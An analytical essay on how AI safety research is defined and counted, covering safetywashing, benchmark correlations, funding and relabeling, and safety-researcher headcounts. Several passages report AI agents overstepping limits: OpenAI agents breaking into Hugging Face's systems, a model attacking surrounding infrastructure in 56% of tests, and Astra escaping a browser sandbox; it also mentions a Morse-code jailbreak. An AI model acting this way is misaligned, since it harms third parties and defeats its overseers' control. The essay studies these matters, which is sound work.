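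Their most useful finding is that correlations across a small sample of models can be misleading. Among seven models, those better at recognizing harmless behavior as harmless seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is better than seven, but many came from the same few families, and differences of ten or fifteen points between their benchmarks probably mean little.

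The newer evidence on propensity tests is mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found general capability "largely decoupled" from how safely a model tends to behave. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made unsafe choices in 2.2% and 7.8% of standard tests, but rates rose as high as 59.3% when the tests applied pressure and gave no obvious signs of danger. It is therefore risky to infer a model's tendencies from its capability score or from a single test without pressure.

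### What a correlation can't settle

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good. Safety scores assigned by rolling dice would have a correlation close to zero, but they would measure nothing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't necessarily mean the tests are badly designed, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that aren't correlated with each other.

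A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. The correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, so researchers might do better to work on something else. Ren and colleagues draw this conclusion, but add that overall risk may still rise because the same improvements make misuse easier.

The method also sometimes confuses incompetence with safety. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, rates an agent as safer the less of a harmful task it completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable of the 18 models, had the best score. It may have refused the tasks or just been bad at them.

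Dangerous-capability tests invert the method's logic. Their scores should rise with general capability, because a more capable model is better able to help make a weapon. Ren and colleagues therefore reversed the score on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so that less hazardous knowledge counted as safer. Without the reversal, the correlations of −81.1% to −87.5% would be positive and as strong as those of most capability benchmarks. They conclude that such tests are not prone to safetywashing, because a developer who merely builds a better model gets a worse score. That is true of the reversed score, but a company could instead report the unreversed score, which improves with capability, and not present the result as a danger.

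### Astra as a test case

In 2026 a dangerous-capability result had visible consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the company may not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

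Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August OpenAI concluded from its tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model, Astra. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while working on it. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser, where it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

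OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, and delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

Not everything that happened that summer resulted from the tests. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives that incident and the early evidence about Astra as two separate reasons for stronger safeguards. The limits on access are the clearest effect of the tests, because the company's rule tied those limits to the threshold that Astra had crossed.

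There is a good case for calling this safety research. The tests measured an ability that could cause serious harm against a threshold set beforehand, and a different result would probably have led to a faster and wider release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats assessing such capabilities, and a system's propensity to use them, as a necessary part of judging risk.

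The same post also supports the case against counting such tests as safety research. Alongside the warnings, OpenAI described Astra as more capable than its predecessor while needing far less output, and reported a perfect benchmark score. A customer who wants to find flaws in software could read this as a recommendation. Ren and colleagues point out that any benchmark both informs policy and gives developers something to compete on. Engineers can train a model to do well on an exploit test, and the techniques that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability can also make it more dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus* therefore distinguishes testing for dangerous capabilities from methods for eliciting more of them, which could be sensitive to share.

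OpenAI also ran propensity tests. In simulated versions of the setting behind the Hugging Face break-in, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Without these results, a reader would know what Astra could do to a network but not whether it was inclined to. But OpenAI ran the tests on its own models, in conditions it designed after the incident, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem. The Singapore paper cautions that current tests can't rule out a harmful capability or behavior. It mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release.

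### Does the result change a safety decision?

A capability test counts as safety research if some plausible result would lead someone to make a different decision to prevent harm, such as whether to train or release a model, who gets access, or which safeguards to add. Choosing a price or a marketing claim doesn't count. This criterion is better than the subject or the correlation, since neither settles whether a test is safety research.

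| Use of a test | Safety decision that it could change | Counts as safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, to compare a new model with its rivals | None | No |
| MMLU, to decide when to run dangerous-capability tests | When to look for danger | Yes, for this use |
| Weapons-knowledge questions, before and after an attempt to remove the knowledge | Whether the removal works well enough to rely on | Yes |
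| Exploit test, with a threshold that triggers limits on access | Who may use the model | Yes |
| The same exploit test, only in a launch announcement | None | No |
| Test of whether an agent stays within its permissions | Whether it may work unsupervised | Yes |

A test that finds no danger and leads to a normal release still counts as safety research if a worse result would have stopped or changed the release. Whatever a company calls its test, it doesn't count if the threshold is so high that no likely result could reach it, because the test is then not tied to a real decision.

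One objection is that the same experiment can move in and out of safety research when a company rewrites its policy. This is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks of a field as a set of topics, but it fits how people use capability tests, and defining safety by its aims raised a similar problem. A decision is at least easier to check than an aim, because outsiders can look for a written threshold and for what the company did when a model reached it, although they usually have to take the company's word for the result. In the Astra case, OpenAI wrote the rule and judged both that the model had met it and that the safeguards were good enough.

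University researchers' work is harder to judge, because they rarely decide anything about a model's release. A fair test of a published paper is whether it names the harm, the decision and roughly the result that ought to change that decision. A benchmark of chemistry knowledge with one sentence about weapons in the introduction would fail, while one that tested the steps where would-be weapon makers usually get stuck could pass. Readers would have to judge from the full text, since abstracts seldom include this detail.

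This criterion would probably remove much of the capability testing in Strauss and colleagues' broad count. It would keep most of Silva's 11 papers and add some that she filed under red-teaming, along with tests that companies publish only in the documents for new models. Nobody has applied this criterion to capability tests from before and after 2023, so the number that were relabeled is unknown.

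## Did funding and prestige cause the change of name?

Funding and prestige probably encouraged some researchers to label their work "safety", but no published study appears to show that they caused relabeling in AI. The rewards for using the word grew after 2023, and so did its use. But chatbots spread in the same years and brought new harms, which would have made the word more common even without those rewards.

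If funding and prestige caused the change of name, researchers should have adopted the label faster where it brought them more of either, and dropped it where it began to bring them less. Their work would also have to stay much the same, since a grant that changes what someone studies has funded new research, not just a new label.

Ren and colleagues think that some researchers frame capability work as safety to appeal to grantmakers, and that companies do it to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory scrutiny. They also think that papers by safety teams or famous safety researchers tend to count as safety by default, even when they would be seen as ordinary capability papers with slight reframing and different authors. They did not test these claims, though it would be easy to test the effect of author names by having people sort papers with and without them. Silva attributes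 the shift of attention toward catastrophic risk to "political and monetary influence", but the titles and abstracts she studied do not show who paid for the work.

### Rewards for the safety label

The creation of government AI safety institutes only partly fits the timing of the rise in safety papers. The British government set up the first publicly backed institute in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, and the US government announced its own the same month. Silva's count of safety papers more than tripled in 2024. But AAAI and ICLR had closed submissions for their 2024 conferences by the end of September 2023, so researchers wrote those papers before either institute existed. A breakdown of the 2024 papers by conference would show how much of the rise came too early for the institutes to have caused it.

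Funders also helped decide what "safety" covered. In December 2023 OpenAI invited grant proposals on the alignment and safety of superhuman AI, with topics including adversarial robustness and interpretability. Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risk, included adversarial machine learning in its 2025 call for technical safety proposals. Robustness researchers who applied to either were using the funder's term for their work, so any relabeling was as much the funder's choice as theirs. But both funders cared mainly about advanced AI, so they were probably paying researchers to change what they worked on as well as what they called it.

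Other funders rewarded a different label. DARPA funded research on adversarial attacks as security work, so American researchers could get public money for it without calling it safety.

Some people who received money for "AI safety" had used the word "safety" long before it was fashionable. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) lists its author's affiliation as a doctoral training center in AI safety at the University of York. The center is named partly after UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. Habli comes from safety engineering, where a system is usually called safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) explains this usage and notes that international standards for cars and industrial electronics share it, so an engineer who moves from railway signals to self-driving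 cars and calls both jobs safety hasn't relabeled anything.

Conference organizers attached the label too. Authors submitting to ICLR must choose a subject area, and for 2024 the organizers put fairness, safety and privacy in a single area, to which they added alignment for 2025. A count by subject area would therefore include privacy papers as safety papers, whatever their authors called them. AAAI opened a special track on safe and robust AI for its 2023 conference, and submissions closed about three months before ChatGPT was released, so organizers were grouping robustness with safety before most of the recent money arrived.

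### How governments and advocates widened the word

Politicians had their own reasons for using "safety" broadly. Brian J. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, quotes a speech that US Vice President Kamala Harris gave during the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. She called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. The British government's discussion paper for the summit covered bias and labor market disruption as well as misuse and loss of control. The government's new institute also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety.

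The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued in 2023 that the government should adopt an expansive definition of AI safety. People who worried about discrimination had good reason to want it included, because governments were building institutions around the word "safety". The reward they sought was political attention to a problem they already worked on.

Fearnley and Habli attribute the broader meaning of "safety" in AI mostly to changes in the technology. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm, such as "bullying", gradually come to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. They argue that "safety" in AI has likewise expanded to cover milder harms, such as effects on mood and wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction. AI systems can now cause harms that older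 machines could not, such as deepfakes or emotional dependence on a chatbot, and people needed a word for them.

This account depends on taking the original meaning of safety from engineering, which makes extinction a late addition. Writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worrying about extinction well before most machine learning researchers talked about safety. Fearnley and Habli also trace definitions without counting how often people used them. They don't rule out funding and prestige as causes, since they acknowledge that political actors sometimes broaden concepts on purpose and that the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding.

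If new harms caused the change of name, the "safety" label would spread to papers on new problems, such as dependence on chatbots. New harms would not explain putting "safety" in the title of another paper on tiny pixel changes, so papers on old problems are the best place to look for an effect of money.

### What happened when governments dropped the word

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Researchers who had adopted the word to please those governments then had a reason to drop it.

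Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also presented the change as a way to help the economy grow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. The government had declined that same week to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* interpreted the two decisions as a sign that Britain would put innovation ahead of regulation.

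The government said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which removed part of its original remit. Computing's report that it would also drop "the risks of AI" seems to be wrong. In a written statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) republished, Kyle said that Britain must not ignore the possibility of risks from the models themselves, as opposed to people who misuse them. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would also have a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office.

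Supporters and critics disagreed about how much had changed. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in a statement reprinted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* that its focus had been on security "from the start". If so, the government had removed "safety" from the name of an institute that already worked on security. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who saw a pivot from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cites a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory as evidence of a turn toward military uses. Both sides may be partly right. It is unclear how much research on bias the institute had ever done, so ministers may have dropped a plan rather than an existing program.

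American officials went further in changing the vocabulary. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST, the standards agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists who worked with the institute. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as an end to censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. But the center kept the job of testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

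Officials in both countries kept the tests closest to catastrophic-risk work but dropped fairness and the word "safety". A count of government programs by name would therefore show a fall in safety work in 2025.

Nobody appears to have measured whether researchers also changed their wording. Silva's 2025 count can't show this, partly because she sorted papers by content and partly because AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NAACL had closed submissions before Kyle's announcement. She collected 2026 papers but left them out because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

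The limited evidence suggests that the vocabulary changed more than the subject. In July 2025 Britain's renamed AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research. By June 2026 it described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which would have fit its old name equally well.

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an online essay, recounts a conversation in which a researcher said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The essay adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. This is only one conversation, but it shows that the word "safety" can embarrass people as well as reward them, and that they can use "alignment" instead.

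Even a careful study of 2025 would be a weak test of whether funding and prestige caused the relabeling, because governments were only one source of both. Companies and philanthropists kept funding safety research under that name, so researchers who didn't depend on government programs had little reason to change what they called their work.

### Companies and the safety label

The safety label helps companies mainly with customers, recruits and regulators. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post that other writers were linking to by February 2023, compared safety-washing to greenwashing, in which firms exaggerate how much they do for the environment. It warned that AI companies might choose whichever approach to safety suited them, publicize a safety team without giving it much power, or say "safety" when they meant other things the public wants, such as models that aren't biased or hateful.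 The last tactic is close to relabeling. However, the post's detailed examples came from hotels and meat producers, and its author claimed no expertise in the subject.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, finds that discrimination and hate speech have been a primary safety consideration throughout generative AI's development. This timing counts against the idea that companies brought bias into "safety" to improve their image. Companies that used the word this way from the beginning weren't relabeling, although someone who reserves "safety" for catastrophic risk might still find the usage misleading.

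The US government also rewarded companies for broad safety work. In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, companies promised to advance AI safety research and to empower their trust-and-safety teams, which traditionally moderate content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on both promises. It counted the research promise as met if a company produced research or tools for safeguards and safety evaluations, so a company could probably pass with work on filtering abusive text.

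The most detailed study of how companies use the word "safety" is *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), which covers 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies described risks ranging from toxicity and bias to biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. They presented safety as a continuous process that nobody can complete before release, and they shared responsibility among themselves, users and governments without making clear who would answer for actual harm. Such a broad, open-ended idea of safety is convenient for a company because almost any improvement can count as progress. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) make the related complaint that the safety framing treats harm from humanlike chatbots as a malfunction or a user's mistake, and so favors technical fixes over outside oversight.

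However, De and colleagues did not set out to measure relabeling. They finished collecting documents in July 2025 and did not compare earlier years with later ones. They searched for seven words, including "trust" and "transparency", and kept documents that never mentioned safety. Their results therefore describe how companies talk about the subject, but can't show whether companies started calling older work "safety".

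Showing that funding and prestige caused the change of name would require comparing a company's wording over time with what its researchers did. In *Competing visions of ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how OpenAI has used "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" over the years, separating its writing for the public from its writing for academics. If a company's use of "safety" grew much faster in its public documents than in its academic ones, readers could suspect that public relations was the reason.

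*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found 80 papers relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. Papers that a company promoted as safety research but that are missing from the 80 would be worth checking for safetywashing, though many would probably be honest work on bias or privacy.

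### How to test for relabeling

Economists have a way to detect relabeling when the tax system rewards it. China taxes firms at a lower rate if they spend more than a set share of their sales on research and meet other conditions, so a firm just below the threshold has a reason to reclassify other spending as research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues found that unusually many firms reported research spending just above the threshold, and that those firms' administrative costs were unusually low, which suggests that some had reported office expenses as research. They concluded that part of the reported increase in research was relabeling and part was real.

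The method worked because the reward followed a sharp rule and tax records show which spending rose and which fell. A similar study of AI would need a funding call open to only some researchers, a comparable group who could not apply, and readers who judged each paper's methods without seeing how the authors described them. For example, a hypothetical safety call could be open only to robustness researchers at British universities, and the comparison group could work on the same problems in other countries.

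| Share of each group's papers (invented) | Could apply | Could not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Use the word "safety", before the call | 10% | 10% |
| Use the word "safety", after the call | 40% | 30% |
| Measure help with serious harm, before the call | 5% | 5% |
| Measure help with serious harm, after the call | 15% | 15% |

Use of the word rose by 30 percentage points among those who could apply and by 20 points among the others. The 20 points presumably reflect chatbots, fashion and other influences on both groups, which leaves 10 points as the effect of the call. The share of papers that measured help with serious harm rose by the same amount in both groups, so the call changed what researchers called their work without changing the work. If that share had reached 25% among those who could apply, the call would have caused researchers to switch to that kind of work.

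Real data would be harder to interpret. A prominent call can influence people who aren't eligible for it, which would make its effect look smaller than it was, and funders rarely publish the applications they reject. A funder could get a clearer answer by randomly splitting a list of robustness researchers in half and sending everyone the same call, with "safety" in the title for one half and "robustness" for the other. Reviewers could then compare the proposed experiments with both words blacked out.

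## Should renamed work count toward reducing catastrophic risk?

Renamed work should count toward reducing catastrophic risk to the extent that it makes a catastrophe less likely, whatever its name. Some older kinds of research, such as defending models against hostile users, probably help a good deal. Others, such as checking whether a lending algorithm treats groups equally, help very little, though "AI safety" may still be a fair name for both.

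### The case for a broad field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition of AI safety, which includes work on bias, misinformation, privacy and the private concentration of power as well as bioterrorism. The boundary is less clear for power, because they also think that many questions about power and legitimacy aren't naturally questions about harm. Their claim is about which concept of AI safety people ought to have, and they judge each candidate by how well it explains what unites the field's central projects and helps to reduce harm.

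Supporters of a broad definition of AI safety point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that robustness and interpretability have no deep connection to catastrophe. A definition limited to future catastrophes would exclude much of the work that people in the field treat as central. It would also obscure common causes. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text that developers trained them on.

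For the second purpose, they compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they would prevent, the second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically dismiss some useful projects and experts. They also worry about gatekeeping. For example, two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, and only the team that already believed in catastrophic risk would present its results as lessons about future systems.

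The argument about common causes is fairly persuasive, but harms with the same cause may still need different remedies. A filter that catches slurs may miss a politely worded question about nerve agents. Many harms also have different causes. The reasons a pretrial detention algorithm treats defendants unequally have little to do with why a chatbot might help a terrorist.

The argument from the three communities is largely circular, because the first community is defined as ranking projects correctly. A real community with a broad remit might drift toward whatever harms are easiest to study, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that it is much easier to do and assess work on existing systems. A specialist field also needn't make other problems worse, just as cancer researchers don't harm heart patients by leaving them to cardiologists. The comparison is weaker in politics, though, where officials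 may consult only the experts who carry the "safety" label.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reached a similar view in *AI Safety for Everyone* after reviewing 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, collected by November 2023. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as classifiers that perform badly when some training labels are wrong. The least common was undesirable behavior, which covers problems such as agents that resist correction and includes the few papers about existential risk. They argue that tying AI safety to existential risk excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public and gives people who doubt such risks a reason to resist safety measures. They stress that they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk.

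The review is good evidence that safety research was already varied before the recent surge, but its method exaggerates the variety. Every paper from the databases had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which favors the statistical literature on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers that gave no clear safety motive, but they also left out forum posts and most preprints, where researchers publish much of the work on catastrophic risk.

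### Why a count needs the narrower category

A count of catastrophic-risk work would need a narrower category even if Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about the name. In response to the fear that a broad field would neglect catastrophe, they say that such work would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it wouldn't. Checking whether a broad field gives catastrophe the attention it deserves requires knowing how much research deals with it, so their own proposal requires a separate count. If a field had 1,000 fairness researchers and ten people working to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons, the total of 1,010 wouldn't show how well prepared the world was for an engineered pandemic.

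Silva uses a narrow definition but objects to the values behind it. She calls it a design choice, and chose it because it determines which risks trigger action under companies' safety policies. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, she argues that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic, and that people separate "catastrophe" from "bias" by who is harmed, not by how severe the harm is.

Part of this objection is hard to dismiss. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) defined severe harm from AI as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. Silva cites a study of a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and such an algorithm could plausibly contribute to more than 100 deaths if enough hospitals used it. A narrow count could therefore miss some severe harms, so it should list the ones it covers, such as loss of control, weapons and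 large cyberattacks. Leaving out discrimination doesn't imply that it matters less, and someone could count the research on it separately.

Counting work by motive would be no better than counting it by name, because researchers can give the same work different aims. After the 2021 agenda on machine learning safety, Hendrycks co-wrote a forum post that presented many of the same problems, including robustness to attacks, in terms of existential risk. According to the post, the earlier paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of that risk.

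### When safety work is product work

People who want to prevent catastrophe can also end up doing work that mainly makes a product fit to sell. They may reason that advanced AI could be disastrous, that aligning it therefore matters most, and that practicing on today's chatbots is the best way to prepare. They then test, attack and monitor those chatbots, which companies would have paid someone to do anyway because customers don't want a chatbot that insults them. Each step is reasonable, but they are now working on how to release the current system instead of how to control one more capable than people. Their work might increase the danger if safer products sell faster and the revenue pays for more capable models.

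Researchers can also misread their results. If a model lies in a scenario where lying is the obvious way to reach its assigned goal, the result shows that it can reason through the scenario, but is much weaker evidence that it has goals of its own.

This worry is less convincing for systems that act with little supervision. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, work on keeping agents inside their test environments was both product safety and practice for preventing loss of control. But it is a good reason not to give an experiment full credit just because the researchers sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe.

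### Which older fields help

Defenses against the misuse of language models have the strongest link to catastrophic risk, because developers use the same refusal training and filters to block requests for help with scams and weapons. Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition for safety, since harm can follow when an attacker defeats a part of a system that its security depends on. They also explain that rare failures matter because an attacker who finds a fault that ordinary users would trigger once in a million attempts may be able to trigger it every time.

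A skeptic can reply that many of these studies never measure whether models give dangerous help, and that the defenses often fail against determined attackers. A method that stops casual users from getting insults out of a chatbot may do nothing against a skilled person who wants help making a pathogen. This is a strong reason to give general defenses only partial credit and reserve full credit for studies that measure whether attackers still get dangerous help.

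Robustness research on narrow image classifiers has a weaker link to catastrophic risk, since building a weapon doesn't require fooling a stop-sign detector. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields by how much they help to prevent AI risks comparable to human extinction. He gave robustness to changing conditions 1 out of 10, though he called the scores "entirely subjective". He expected companies to fund robustness research without encouragement and to use the progress mostly to release products sooner.

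Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. For example, a company might release a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If research raises reliability from 5 to 7, the company can release at a speed of 3 instead of 5, and the public gets a more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other qualities that companies in effect wait until it reaches a fixed level. In that case, research leads to an earlier release but leaves reliability on release day about the same.

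A better argument for counting the image research is that the filters around a chatbot are often classifiers too. Qi and colleagues note that these filters remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the older field's lessons about testing defenses apply to them. But people can use those lessons without another paper on image classifiers, so the argument supports crediting past work more than new work of the same kind.

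Group fairness metrics have little direct link to catastrophic risk. Checking whether loan approval rates match across groups doesn't make it harder to build a weapon or easier to stop a system that resists control. Yet Critch gave fairness 6 out of 10, far above robustness, because of its political effects. Companies can resist a rule by claiming that nobody could comply with it. Research showing that a demand such as "AI should be fair" is feasible weakens that excuse and makes it more credible that society can govern AI at all. Critch thought preventing extinction would depend on such governance, though he acknowledged that most fairness researchers did not have existential risk in mind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda Critch co-wrote, also argues that many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts in safety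 and ethics.

Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective, such as calls for rules that favor established companies over newcomers, so making regulation easier doesn't reliably make people safer. There are also many steps between a fairness metric and an effective rule on dangerous AI, and other events could have built support for regulation without the metric. The political benefit may be real, but nobody has shown how large it is.

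### Two questions that need different counts

To measure how much current work reduces catastrophic risk, whatever its name or motive, a counter should include older kinds of work in every year and credit them according to their benefits. Relabeling doesn't change the result, because a useful robustness paper is equally useful under either name.

The other question is how much of the effort added since 2023 would not have happened anyway. Researchers who only relabeled their work add nothing here, however useful it is, because they were already doing it. Those who switched to safety work add the difference in value between their new work and their old work. People new to research add the full value of their work, unless they would have done something similar without the surge of interest in safety. The count should also exclude work that companies needed to sell chatbots.

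Critch gave interpretability 8 out of 10 for its help in preventing existential catastrophe. His score for how neglected it was fell from 8 in 2015 to 6 in 2020, and he predicted 2 for 2030 because he expected companies to need interpretability to develop their products. If he was right, an interpretability researcher hired in 2026 reduces risk but adds less to what would have happened anyway than one hired in 2015.

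### Weights of 1, a fraction and 0

A simple scheme for giving partial credit uses three weights. Work that directly measures or tries to prevent mass harm gets a weight of 1. Examples are tests of whether a model gives real help with weapons, and methods for containing a model that tries to get around its safeguards. Work that strengthens shared safeguards or explains how general-purpose models work gets a fraction, m. Work with little direct link, including group fairness metrics and new studies of narrow image classifiers, gets 0. If n₁ people do the first kind of work and n₂ the second, the weighted total is

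n₁ + m × n₂.

These weights are judgments, and so is the decision about where each project belongs. Suppose a field grew from 60 people in 2022 to 100 now. The number working directly on mass harm rose from 5 to 15, the number on general jailbreak defenses or the interpretability of language models rose from 20 to 50, and the number on fairness metrics or image classifiers stayed at 35. Suppose too that companies would still have hired 20 of the 30 people who joined the second group, because they needed chatbots they could sell, while the ten who joined the first group came only because of the surge of interest in safety.

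| | m = 0.1 | m = 0.25 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people who work directly on mass harm | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 people on shared safeguards or interpretability | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 35 people on fairness metrics or image classifiers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total now | 20 | 27.5 | 40 |
| Added since 2022 that would not have happened anyway | 11 | 12.5 | 15 |

The weighted total doubles from 20 to 40 as m rises from 0.1 to 0.5, although the work itself does not change. The added effort rises only from 11 to 15, because companies would have paid for most of the growth in the middle group anyway.

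The total also depends on where the boundaries between groups are drawn. If 15 of the 35 people study image classifiers, and a reader thinks the lessons from their work carry over well enough to give them the middle weight, m, the total rises by 1.5 when m is 0.1 and by 7.5 when m is 0.5.

Experts can help choose the weights, but they are unlikely to settle the matter. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate how much progress in different areas would reduce severe harm, and 53 did so. On a scale from 1 to 5, two areas scored 4.67: testing whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which had only three ratings, and monitoring AI agents, which had nine. The experts rated areas they knew well, so many were probably judging their own fields, which may have pushed the scores up. The survey also left out governance and social research, so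 its scores are little help in weighing an indirect political benefit like the one Critch saw in fairness.

Individuals can disagree by more than the range from 0.1 to 0.5. Critch gave preference learning, which underlies much of today's alignment training, 1 out of 10 because he thought progress in alignment would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano saw a direct benefit, because developers who can better control what their systems try to do are less likely to release one that does something nobody wants. Someone convinced by Critch's argument might even want to give some alignment work a negative weight, which the scheme doesn't allow. Anyone who publishes a weighted count should therefore give totals for both a low and a high value of m, and list the kinds of work in each group.

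## How many people work on catastrophic risk, and how fast has the number grown?

Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed public count. Counting people whose work is only partly about catastrophic risk as fractions of a worker lowers the total to between 430 and 710. By either measure, the total has grown two- to fourfold since 2022, much more slowly than the number of safety papers.

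### Two counts, three years apart

The usual figures come from Stephen McAleese, who posts on LessWrong. He measures staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers make one FTE. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he counted 277 FTEs in technical research and 86 in other work such as policy, which he rounded to 300 and 100. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he found about 600 technical FTEs and 500 in other work, including governance, forecasting and advocacy.

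Both times, he listed the organizations he knew of, estimated how many people at each worked on safety, and added up the estimates. For the 2025 count, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organization's publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

McAleese gave each 2022 estimate a lower and an upper bound, which add up to 140 and 761 people. That range probably overstates the uncertainty in his guesses, since it assumes they were all too high or all too low, but it doesn't account for organizations he never found. Other estimates from 2022 put the technical staff at 100 to 200, and the career advice organization 80,000 Hours estimated 300 people in total, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,500. McAleese gave no range for 2025.

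He also fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025, which gave growth of 21% a year for technical staff and 24% for the number of technical organizations. He reports growth of about 30% a year for other staff, but he fitted a straight line to those figures, which does not give a constant percentage rate.

No newer full count appears to exist. Growth of 21% would have brought the technical staff to about 730 by the autumn of 2026, but such projections have been wrong before. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he found 604.

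### Today's staff in yesterday's organizations

McAleese had no yearly staff numbers, so he calculated the 21% figure by assuming that every organization had been its 2025 size since it opened. His model therefore has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. It also has about 50 people in the whole field in 2015. A commenter who was around then would have guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

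This assumption makes the headcounts for early years too high, which lowers measured growth. In his 2022 post, McAleese had instead assumed that each organization grew steadily from zero, and he estimated growth of 28% a year.

The effect is easy to see in 2022, because he had counted 277 technical FTEs that year. The organizations on his 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 at their 2025 sizes. The 2025 figure is 604, so growth since 2022 is 30% a year measured from 277 and 16% a year measured from 386.

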